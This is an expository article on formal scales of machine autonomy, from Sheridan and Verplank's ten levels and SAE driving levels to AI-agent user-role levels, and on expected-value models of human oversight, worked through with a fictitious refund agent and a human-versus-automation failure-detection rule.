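# Formal models of machine autonomy levels and their trade-off with human oversight

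## Autonomy, oversight and expected value

A machine's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding, approving or correcting them. An autopilot that holds an aircraft on its glide path has some autonomy. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose steps and software tools to carry them out, and it also has some autonomy when it books a flight or changes a file without asking. Engineers have long sorted such machines into levels of autonomy, which rank the ways to divide decisions between a machine and a person. Other researchers have used decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to work out which division is best in a given case.

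Checking every action takes a person's time and slows the machine down, but a machine that nobody checks will eventually do something its owner would have stopped. Whether checking every action is worthwhile depends on how often the machine errs, how much harm an error does, how much time and delay a check adds, and how good the checker is.

### Ability, permission and intervention

In ordinary use, "autonomy" can mean what a machine is able to do, what its owners let it do alone, or how often a person steps in. Legal definitions also mix these meanings. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), includes both independence from human involvement and the capability to operate without human intervention, though a machine can have either without the other.

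In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz formally define ability. A robot's behavior potential is the set of all state sequences that its algorithm can bring about within a time limit, and its success potential is the subset of those sequences that pass through a goal state. The robot's *fulfillment* is the size of its success potential divided by the size of its behavior potential, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the robot manages without help. A machine may need no help because it is very able or because its task is very small. For example, a thermostat wired to a strong enough air conditioner has a fulfillment of exactly 1 because the room always ends up cool enough, even though the thermostat can only turn a cooler on and off.

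Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its ability. An agent that does well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which in their usage grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while one that has many tools but often asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and examines how designers can change either property.

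In software, a single setting can determine whether an agent has permission to act without human input. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, has a parameter for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". According to Cihon and colleagues, an agent set to "always" seeks input from a person after every step, while one set to "never" does not wait for anyone once it has started. Both agents can use the same language model.

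How often people step in has to be observed. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) includes the *human intervention rate* in its survey of metrics, defined as the share of tasks in a run in which a supervisor had to approve, roll back or otherwise correct something. A low rate is ambiguous because it can mean either that the machine seldom errs or that the supervisor has stopped looking.

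Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code, shows why it matters to distinguish permission from intervention. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the figure rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). Experienced users therefore give the agent more autonomy when it is measured by permission, but less when it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which includes the model, the product around it and the user's habits. The figures fit that view better than they fit any ranking of models alone.

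### Oversight and control actions

Human oversight is a person's ability, in practice, to notice what a machine is doing and to approve, change or stop it. The qualification "in practice" excludes a good deal. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what the person in charge of it needs. Their answer has four parts:

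- causal power, meaning that something the person can do would make a real difference;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough to see the risk and to know which action would avert it;
- self-control, meaning that the person can decide on that action and follow through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues treat causal power and self-control as conditions that a person either meets or fails. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does someone whose stop button is broken. Someone whose job is so dull that their attention drifts has a working button but lacks self-control in the sense Sterz and colleagues require. Real reviewers meet these conditions to a degree, and an expected-value calculation must include that degree, usually as the probability that the reviewer catches an error.

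A *control action* is a move that settles who decides or whether an action goes ahead. Asking, approving, vetoing, taking over and switching off are all control actions. Reading a log is not, although it may lead to one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which "control" requires both oversight of a system and the ability to adjust or halt it. Machines as well as people can take control actions. A machine does so by *deferring*, which means letting a person decide instead of acting at once. The *review cost* is the time, effort or delay involved in a person checking one action.

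### The refund agent

The *expected value* of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *The Value of Information in War* gives an everyday example. On a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, a person without an umbrella risks ruining a $500 suit, so the expected loss is 10% of $500, or $50. This is the average loss per day over many such days.

Now take an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop. Each refund it proposes is right with probability 0.95. A right refund is worth 10 to the shop, a wrong one costs 100, and a blocked one is worth 0. A check by a person costs 2. (The numbers are fictitious.) If the agent acts alone, the expected value per refund is

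0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

Suppose instead that the agent asks a reviewer who catches every error and lets every right refund through. The wrong refunds now bring 0 instead of −100, and the shop pays for a check each time:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 2 = 9.5 − 2 = 7.5.

| | Refund is right (95%) | Refund is wrong (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
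| Agent asks a perfect reviewer | 8 | −2 | 7.5 |

The *value of a control action* is the expected value when the action is available or taken, minus the expected value when it is not. Here, the value of "ask" is 7.5 − 4.5 = 3. In 100 typical refunds, checking loses 2 on each of the 95 right ones (190 in total) and saves 98 on each of the 5 wrong ones (490 in total). The shop therefore gains 300, or 3 per refund.

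Calculations of this type go back to 1966, when Ronald Howard of Stanford invented information value theory, according to *The Value of Information in War*. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied similar reasoning to software that helps its user. Its example was LookOut, an email assistant that had to decide when to offer help with scheduling a meeting. In a university lecture on the paper, Mutlu quotes its central principle that the ideal action under uncertainty depends on weighing expected costs against expected benefits.

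### What the 3 means

The 3 is the difference in value between two courses of action, so it depends on which two are compared. If the shop would otherwise refuse every refund, which is worth 0, asking is worth 7.5 more.

artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, defines the value of information as a difference too: the value of the best plan with the information, minus the value of the best plan without it. In the textbook's own umbrella problem, a person who sees only a forecast can expect 77 and a person who knows the weather can expect 91, so knowing the weather is worth 14. This value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. It is zero when the best decision would be the same whatever the news turned out to be. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?* extends the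 point to control, which also has no value to someone unwilling to change their decision.

The rule that the value of information is never negative applies before subtracting the cost of getting it. Without the review cost, the perfect check is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so the shop should pay at most 5 for one. Once the cost is included, asking can easily be a mistake. If the agent improves until 99% of its refunds are right, acting alone is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 and asking is worth 9.9 − 2 = 7.9. The value of asking has fallen from 3 to −1, with the same reviewer and the same prices. Models of when to ask turn this change of sign into a threshold. The values matter as much as the probabilities. At the original 95%, if a wrong refund cost 40 instead of 100, acting alone and asking would both be worth 7.5, so asking would gain nothing.

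The value of 3 also depends on both the agent and the reviewer. If the perfect reviewer is replaced by one who approves everything unread, asking yields 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the value of asking falls to −2. The agent and its permission to act are the same in both cases, so an auditor who inspected only the agent could not tell them apart. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* can accommodate such cases because it treats observing and controlling as interventions that change the structure of the original decision problem, and it models imperfect interventions as well as ideal ones.

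The power to intervene can do harm when knowledge does not come with it. In the textbook's fire-alarm problem, a person must decide whether to call the fire department and may check for smoke first. The best plan has an expected value of −22.6. If the person can also make or prevent smoke at will, the value rises to −2.0 when they can see whether there is a fire. When they cannot, it falls to −23.2, because smoke that they control is no longer a sign of fire. The example illustrates numerically the requirement by Sterz and colleagues for epistemic access as well as causal power.

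### From one decision to many

A refund is over in one step. Other machines face a chain of choices in which each one affects what comes next, and the standard model for that is the *Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The value of taking action a in state s, and following the policy afterwards, is

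Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states, V(s′) is the value of being in s′ under the policy, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

artint.info's *Decision Processes*, from the same textbook, works through a small example. Sam is either healthy or sick and spends each weekend partying or relaxing. For a sick Sam, partying brings a reward of 2 and relaxing brings 0, but the chance of being healthy the next weekend is 10% after a party and 50% after a rest. With γ = 0.8 and the best policy from then on, being healthy is worth 35.71 and being sick 23.81. Relaxing while sick is then worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 35.71 + 0.5 × 23.81) = 23.81, and partying while sick is worth only 22.0. Someone who compared the immediate rewards would choose wrongly.

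Oversight can also affect later steps. A question to the reviewer may cost 2 today and leave the agent better informed or the reviewer more tired tomorrow, and the one-step sum for the refund agent misses both effects. A machine following a policy may also have no single level of autonomy. If the shop's policy is to pay small refunds at once and ask about large ones, the agent acts alone in one state and under review in the other. All this assumes that the machine can observe its current state. If it gets only noisy observations, the model becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, and the policy must be based on the history of the machine's observations and actions.

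### Kinds of scale

Levels of autonomy, intervention rates and expected values are all numbers, but the same arithmetic is not valid for all of them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains his principle using length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so only statistics that do not depend on the choice between them are meaningful.

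On an *ordinal scale* only the order has meaning. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists street numbers as an example. On one side of a street, number 40 lies beyond number 20, but not necessarily twice as far along. On an *interval scale* differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A *ratio scale*, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using these categories to guide statistical practice, but it remains true that ranking levels of autonomy does not establish the distances between them.

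Those levels are ordinal, so a shop that runs one agent at level 2 and another at level 4 cannot conclude that its agents run at level 3 on average. An intervention rate is on a ratio scale, so 10% of tasks is twice 5%. Expected values are generally on an interval scale, like temperatures, so their differences are meaningful but their ratios are not. If 50 is added to every outcome in the refund example, acting alone is worth 54.5 and asking is worth 57.5. The difference is still 3, but asking no longer looks two-thirds better. If the values are sums of money, zero has a natural meaning and the ratio is meaningful too. Differences in expected value can be averaged if they are in the same unit, so a shop whose two agents gain 3 and 5 from asking gains 4 on average.

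## The ten-level scale of 1978 and the scales that followed it

Levels of autonomy began with underwater robots. In the 1970s divers were reaching the maximum depth at which they could work safely, and remotely operated vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms were taking over some of their jobs. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how a person controls such a vehicle as a computer takes over more of the work. They did not think anyone could yet build a robot to do the whole job alone. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, explains that they therefore proposed levels of automation to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy. They also proposed supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to machines and then monitors the machines.

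### Ten ways to share one decision

The original table was three pages long and listed the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows between them. Most later writers use a shorter list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The first two columns below follow that list, and the other two describe what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do | What the person learns |
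|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Everything | Whatever they find out themselves |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose any option | All the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among the few | The few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow the suggestion or not | The suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse | The suggestion, before anything happens |
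| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a restricted time | Veto in time | The planned action, before it happens |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Nothing beforehand | The action, always |
| 8 | Acts | Nothing beforehand | The action, if they ask |
| 9 | Acts | Nothing beforehand | The action, if the computer decides to tell them |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing | Nothing |

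Up to level 4, the computer takes over finding and narrowing down options, but the person still chooses and acts. At level 5, the computer also carries out the action, but only after the person agrees. At level 6, it goes ahead if the person does not respond. From level 7 upward, the person cannot stop the action, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out and who controls that.

The list does not specify how long the person has to veto an action at level 6. The short version allows a "restricted time", while in the original the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". An automated refund agent would be at level 6 whether it waited ten seconds or two days, but a clerk who was at lunch could stop the refund only if it waited two days.

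Several quantities change between level 1 and level 10, so the order of the levels depends on how much weight each quantity gets, and the list contains no weights. Johnson and colleagues describe a mixed system that combines the veto of level 6 with the reporting rule of level 8. A footnote to the original table allowed for such variations. The person using the mixed system has more power than at level 7, because they can stop the action, but less information, because they learn the outcome only if they ask. Someone who cares mostly about preventing errors will call the mixed system less autonomous than level 7, while an auditor who cares mostly about records might call it more autonomous.

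Johnson and colleagues also question the lower steps. A computer that filters the options and leaves the choice to a person still has a good deal of control over that choice if the person has no other way to learn what the options are. A refund agent that offers a clerk only "store credit" or "refuse" has already ruled out paying the money back.

Level 10 also covers only "a single elemental decisive step", according to the title of the original table, so a machine at that level may have full autonomy over only a small part of a job. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The thermostat with a fulfillment of 1 is an example.

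The wording of the levels varies between publications, so the same system can be at different levels in different lists. In the paraphrase of the 1978 list in slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, a computer that offers options and recommends one of them is at level 3. In the short list of 2000, it is at level 4. The version that SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, prints for air traffic control also puts the recommendation at level 4, but at level 3 the computer ranks the alternatives instead of cutting them to a few. A claim that a product runs "at level 3" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the list. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published descriptions. By then they had spread well beyond underwater work. For example, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors design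 standard, includes a table of levels.

### A level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of the problem in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a level for each stage instead of a single level overall.

For the refund agent, acquiring information means collecting the customer's message and the order record, and analysis means working out whether the claim fits the shop's rules. The decision is whether to refund, replace or refuse, and the action is transferring the money. An agent that carries out all four stages but waits for a clerk to approve its decision is highly automated at the first two stages, is at level 5 for the decision, and transfers the money itself once the clerk agrees.

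Profiles show differences that a single number omits, but they cannot always be ranked. Suppose an agent in one shop reads every message and checks every order, and a clerk then decides and pays. In another shop, a clerk reads the messages and types in the facts, and an agent then decides and pays. The first agent is more autonomous at the first two stages and less so at the last two. Averaging each agent's four levels would not settle which is more autonomous overall, because the levels are ordinal.

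The stages also affect one another. If the agent misreads a message and passes on a false summary, a clerk who sees only the summary will approve the wrong refund, even if the clerk has full authority at the decision stage. Johnson and colleagues object that the four-stage model leaves out this dependence.

### Who drives, and who takes over

The best-known levels today are for cars. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, sets out six, numbered 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). The levels depend on two terms, which ANSI (2018), the US standards institute, explains. The *dynamic driving task* is all the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic, excluding strategic choices such as where to go. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant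 to work, for instance motorways in dry weather.

At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the person watches the road. At level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At level 4 the system no longer needs that person, because it can handle its own failures within its domain. At level 5 the system is not restricted to a particular domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, revised in September 2026, drops the phrase "full driving automation" for level 5 and describes it as automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive.

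The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on the *fallback*, which SAE International's *J3016* (2016) defines as the response to a system failure or to leaving the domain. Either someone takes over the driving or the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. The standard treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may drive well but be unable to handle its own failure. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 revision recognised that a level 3 system may perform some fallback automatically and that a level 4 system may send some alerts to the people inside. A car's level therefore depends on whether safety requires someone to respond to an alert, not on whether the car issues one.

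These levels have a clearer order than the ten of 1978, because each step up removes a specific duty from the person or a limit on the system, but they still combine several quantities. A level 4 shuttle that serves one car park needs less from people than a level 3 car that works on every motorway, but the car can drive itself in far more places.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts SAE's six levels to artificial agents in general. A grammar checker that changes nothing until the user approves is at L1, "support". A surgical robot that stitches a wound alone but calls a surgeon when it meets unexpected bleeding is at L3, because it decides when to hand control back. A warehouse robot that works continuously under a supervisor who can override it is at L4. An L5 agent is fully autonomous in all conditions. The analogy is imperfect because SAE's levels have no place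 for a person who approves each action in advance. No driver could approve every movement of the wheel, whereas agents that handle refunds or edit files can easily wait for approval.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role the user plays. They illustrate each level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent helps when asked, for example by suggesting search queries or completing code.
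- **Level 2, collaborator.** The user and the agent draw up a plan and divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and consults the user about direction and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
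- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 can be small in practice. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent might pick a format and ask the user to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the computer the same throughout the example to support their claim that the autonomy level is a design decision, separate from capability. The claim is most convincing for moves down the scale, since a developer can make any agent stop and ask more often. A developer can also choose to move an agent up the scale, but how well that works depends on the agent's ability, because errors accumulate over many steps when no one corrects them. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its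 benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

The "user" on this scale can also be another AI system. An agent that consults a second program at every step has a low level, even if no person ever looks at the work. The level therefore describes human oversight only when the user is human.

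### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent together with an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

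Autonomy levels can be used in companies' safety frameworks, some of which set risk thresholds by what a model can do alone. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that earns revenue by itself and a level 4 agent that does so only after a user approves. If approval takes a single click, the two agents pose similar risks, but only the level 5 agent crosses the threshold. The levels can also be used in building teams of agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

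To find an agent's level, they suggest an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a user gives it level 4 help, such as approvals and rejections, then level 3 help, and so on until it reaches the threshold. The result depends on the agent's ability and the threshold, although the level was supposed to be a design decision. For example, the refund agent is right 95% of the time. With a threshold of 95%, it passes alone and is rated level 5, even if the shop has built it to wait for approval. With a threshold of 99%, it fails alone and passes with a perfect reviewer, which puts it at level 4. A certificate would also need a separate test of whether the agent actually stops and waits.

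### Levels in the frameworks of 2026

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adopts the five user roles and adds five levels of agency, which run from a model that only reasons about the text it receives to an agent that makes hard-to-undo changes, such as payments. The paper mainly argues that designers cannot choose autonomy and agency separately. People correct fewer errors as an agent gains autonomy, so designers should limit its powers to what it can handle reliably alone. They can lower agency by, for example, having the agent place refunds in a queue that staff can still edit. To lower autonomy, they can add a *checkpoint*, where the agent always stops, or an *escalation* rule, under which it stops when it judges that it should not go on. The paper sketches curves that join equally workable combinations of autonomy and agency but gives no formula for them.

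It also changes the top role slightly by letting the level 5 observer monitor the agent and intervene, whereas the observer in the original scheme has only the logs and the off-switch.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts the decision and action stages of the four-stage model into five levels for software security, from L0 (manual) to L4 (full autonomy). At L2 a person approves each action. At L3 the machine acts within limits a person set in advance, and the person can veto or halt it in real time. Ghanem assigns these levels to individual actions rather than whole systems, and caps each action's level using five criteria: how much harm an error would do, whether the action can be undone, how little time there is for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs.

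The rule can be applied to refunds fairly easily. A bank transfer is hard to reverse and a clerk has time to review it, so the maximum is L2 if there are order records to check it against. If the shop instead pays small refunds as store credit that its software can cancel at once, and an ordinary program checks each one against the order records, the maximum becomes L3. Every condition for L4 is then met except one, because customers can still lie in their messages. Ghanem lets each organisation decide what counts as "low" or "high" on each criterion, so two shops could apply the rule correctly and reach different levels.

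### The refund agent on each scale

The refund agent could be built in two versions. The *ask-first* agent handles each case by itself up to the payment, then waits for a clerk's approval. The *pay-first* agent pays at once and sends the clerk a list at the end of the day. The shop can switch the pay-first agent off but cannot stop individual payments.

| Scale | Ask-first agent | Pay-first agent |
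|---|---|---|
| Short list of ten levels (1–10) | 5 | 7 |
| SAE driving levels (0–5) | No matching level | 3 or 4, depending on the fallback |
| Driving levels adapted to agents (L0–L5) | L1 | L4 |
| User roles (1–5) | 4 | 5 |
| Security levels (L0–L4) | L2 | L4 |

On the driving levels, the pay-first agent is at level 3 if a clerk must stand by for cases it cannot handle, and at level 4 if it can safely hold those cases by itself. In the four-stage model, the two agents have the same levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, and differ only in how they get from decision to payment.

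The ask-first agent is second from the bottom on Mirsky's scale and second from the top on the scale of user roles. Mirsky's scale puts it at L1 because nothing changes without the user's approval. The approver role depends on how much the agent does before it needs anyone, and this agent reads the message, checks the order and chooses the amount alone. The rating on the scale of user roles also depends on whether a refund is treated as many steps or one action. If each refund is a task of many steps, the clerk approves only the last step and the agent is at level 4. But if each refund counts as one action, the clerk approves every action, which Feng and colleagues would call low autonomy.

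The pay-first agent ranks higher on every scale that has a place for both versions. The scales tend to rank two designs in the same order when the designs differ in only one respect, and to disagree when one respect has to be weighed against another.

### Which level is best

A list of levels helps a designer notice choices that are easy to miss, such as whether a machine should treat a person's silence as approval. It also helps people know what to expect. The driver of a level 3 car knows they must be ready to take over, and a shop can write a one-line rule that forbids a machine to make payments with more autonomy than the approver level allows. But none of these scales can show which level is best for a given task, because that depends on quantities the levels leave out.

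Suppose the reviewer from the refund example is perfect but busy, and looks at only half of the proposed refunds in time. At level 5, a refund that no one looks at does not go out and is worth 0. At level 6 it goes out unchecked. If S is the expected value of acting alone, A the expected value of a checked refund and q the share that the reviewer checks, then

value at level 5 = qA,

value at level 6 = qA + (1 − q)S.

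For the original agent, which is right 95% of the time, A = 7.5 and S = 4.5. With q = 0.5, level 5 is worth 3.75 per refund, level 6 is worth 6 and level 7 is worth 4.5. Even level 7, where the agent acts alone, is better than level 5, where it waits for approvals that often never come. But if the agent is right only 90% of the time, S falls to 9 − 10 = −1 and A to 9 − 2 = 7. Level 5 is then worth 3.5, level 6 is worth 3 and level 7 is worth −1, so approval in advance is the best of the three.

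Level 6 is worth (1 − q)S more than level 5, so as long as the reviewer misses some refunds, level 6 is better exactly when acting alone is worth more than doing nothing. Levels 7 to 10 all have the same value in this calculation, because a report that arrives after a payment cannot change that payment. Reports add value only if someone can use them to recover the money or correct the agent before the next refund.

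## Human or machine: an expected-value rule for detecting failures

The creators of the four-stage model of 2000 advised designers to choose a level of automation by weighing the machine's effect on the people who work with it, then its reliability and the consequences of its errors. According to Frost, Goebel and Celaya, in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, the model's creators acknowledged that they had no rules for choosing a level or weighting these criteria. In the same year, two of them published a rule for a narrower problem in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000). The rule compares the expected value of giving a failure-detection task to a person with that of giving it to an automatic system.

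Engineers already had a looser way to compare people and machines, a well-known list that Fitts edited in 1951. It gives judgment and improvisation as human strengths, and speed and tireless repetition as machine strengths. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, quotes Sheridan's objection that using the list requires context-specific data that mostly do not exist. The list also doesn't show which to choose when the machine misses fewer failures but the person raises fewer false alarms.

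### Deriving the rule

A detector can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a failure that it does not respond to, and a *false alarm* is a response when nothing has failed. Its two correct outcomes are a *hit*, when it responds to a real failure, and a *correct rejection*, when it rightly does nothing. These terms come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, and Sheridan and Parasuraman apply expected value in much the same way. The calculation needs these quantities:

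- p, the prior probability of failure, meaning how likely a failure is before anyone has looked;
- m, the miss rate, which is the share of real failures that the detector misses;
- f, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal cases in which it raises an alarm;
- the values of the four outcomes.

The person and the machine each have their own m and f. The prior probability and the four values are the same whoever does the job. The expected value for either party is

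p × [(1 − m) × hit + m × miss] + (1 − p) × [(1 − f) × correct rejection + f × false alarm].

Let M be the stake of a miss, which is the value of a hit minus the value of a miss. Let F be the stake of a false alarm, which is the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a false alarm. The expression then becomes

B − p m M − (1 − p) f F,

where B is what a perfect detector would be worth. B is the same for both parties, so it disappears when one expected value is subtracted from the other. If a is the person's miss rate minus the machine's, and b is the machine's false-alarm rate minus the person's, the machine is the better choice when

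p a M > (1 − p) b F.

The left side is the gain from the machine missing fewer failures, and the right side is the loss from its additional false alarms.

### A clerk and a program

Suppose the shop is choosing between a clerk and a separate program to check the refund agent's proposals. A "failure" is a wrong refund, and an alarm blocks the payment. With the original values of 10 for a right refund, −100 for a wrong one and 0 for a blocked one, M is 100 and F is 10. The error rates for the clerk and the program are invented. For now, assume their checks cost the same.

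| | Clerk | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Expected value if 5% of refunds are wrong | 8.405 | 8.775 |
| Expected value if 1% of refunds are wrong | 9.601 | 9.355 |

At the agent's original error rate of 5%, the program's fewer misses reduce the expected loss by 0.05 × 0.15 × 100 = 0.75 per refund. Its extra false alarms increase the loss by 0.95 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.38, so the program is better by 0.37.

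If the agent improves until only 1% of its refunds are wrong, the program's advantage from missing fewer wrong refunds shrinks to 0.15 per refund, while the cost of its extra false alarms rises slightly, to 0.396. The clerk is now better by 0.246 per refund, although neither checker has changed. Among 10,000 refunds, 100 are wrong. The program catches 15 more of these than the clerk does, which saves 1,500, but it also blocks 396 more of the 9,900 correct refunds, which costs 3,960. About five in six of the program's alarms are false. The two checkers are equally good when about 2.6% of refunds are wrong.

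Assuming equal costs favors the clerk. If a clerk's check costs 2, as in the original refund example, and the program's check costs nothing, the program is the better choice at both error rates. These costs are easy to add to the comparison, but the result can then depend more on wages than on which one detects failures better.

### Limiting cases and other criteria

Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss limiting cases of their method, several of which follow from the inequality. If the machine has a lower rate of one kind of error and no higher rate of the other, it is the better choice however serious the errors are, provided that both failures and normal cases can occur. As p approaches 0, the choice depends on false-alarm rates because there are almost no failures to miss, and as p approaches 1, it depends on miss rates. A very large M can outweigh a small p, so a machine that raises many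 false alarms may still be the right choice for detecting a rare catastrophe.

The formula also covers detectors whose output doesn't depend on the evidence. A detector that never raises an alarm has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, so using it is equivalent to letting the refund agent act alone. If the detector always raises an alarm, every refund is refused.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also consider criteria other than expected value that statisticians and engineers use, which can give different answers for the same pair of detectors. Suppose the shop wants as few errors as possible. When 5% of refunds are wrong, the clerk errs on 1.95% of all refunds and the program on 5%, so the shop would pick the clerk and lose 0.37 per refund. Counting errors treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, although here a miss is ten times worse.

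Another approach is to cap the miss rate and choose the detector with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the cap. With a cap of 10%, only the program qualifies, however rare wrong refunds become. This method works even when nobody can estimate p or the value of each outcome, but someone still has to choose the cap. A *minimax* rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, also favours the program if the shop knows nothing about p. In the worst case, every refund is wrong, so the clerk is worth −20 and the program −5.

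### Error rates are not fixed

The comparison treats each party's error rates as fixed, but designers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence triggers an alarm. The textbook version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for failures and one for normal cases. Under that assumption, the shop could reset the program from 5% of each error to 1% false alarms and about 17% misses. The program would then match the clerk on false alarms and miss fewer failures, so it would win at every failure probability. The clerk won at a 1% failure probability only because the program was left at a setting suited to a less reliable agent. A fair comparison requires first setting each detector to its best threshold for the job.

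The rule also selects either the clerk or the program, when the shop could use both. If either checker can block a refund and their errors are independent, 1% of wrong refunds get past both, and they block 5.95% of right ones. When 5% of refunds are wrong, the pair is worth 8.885 before costs, slightly more than the program alone. But if the clerk misses everything the program misses, the pair is worth 8.685, less than the program alone, because the clerk adds false alarms without catching anything new.

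This kind of dependence occurs in practice. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which air traffic controllers used a program that predicted conflicts between aircraft up to eight minutes ahead. The program was highly reliable and helped them report conflicts sooner. In one scenario, it failed to flag a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's intended change of course. The controllers noticed that conflict very late or missed it. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than in the same scenario without the program. A miss rate measured when people work alone may therefore be too low for people who work with a reliable machine. Reviewers' error rates can also change with their workload.

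### Who sets the numbers

Someone has to estimate the failure probability p, and people do this badly for rare events. In their review of research on human judgment, Sheridan and Nadler report that people tend to treat 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million as much the same, though under the rule the benefit of catching failures is a thousand times smaller at the second probability. People also often neglect base rates (how common something is in general) and give recent evidence too much weight. A shop that had just paid out a large fraudulent refund might overestimate p and so choose the program for the wrong reason.

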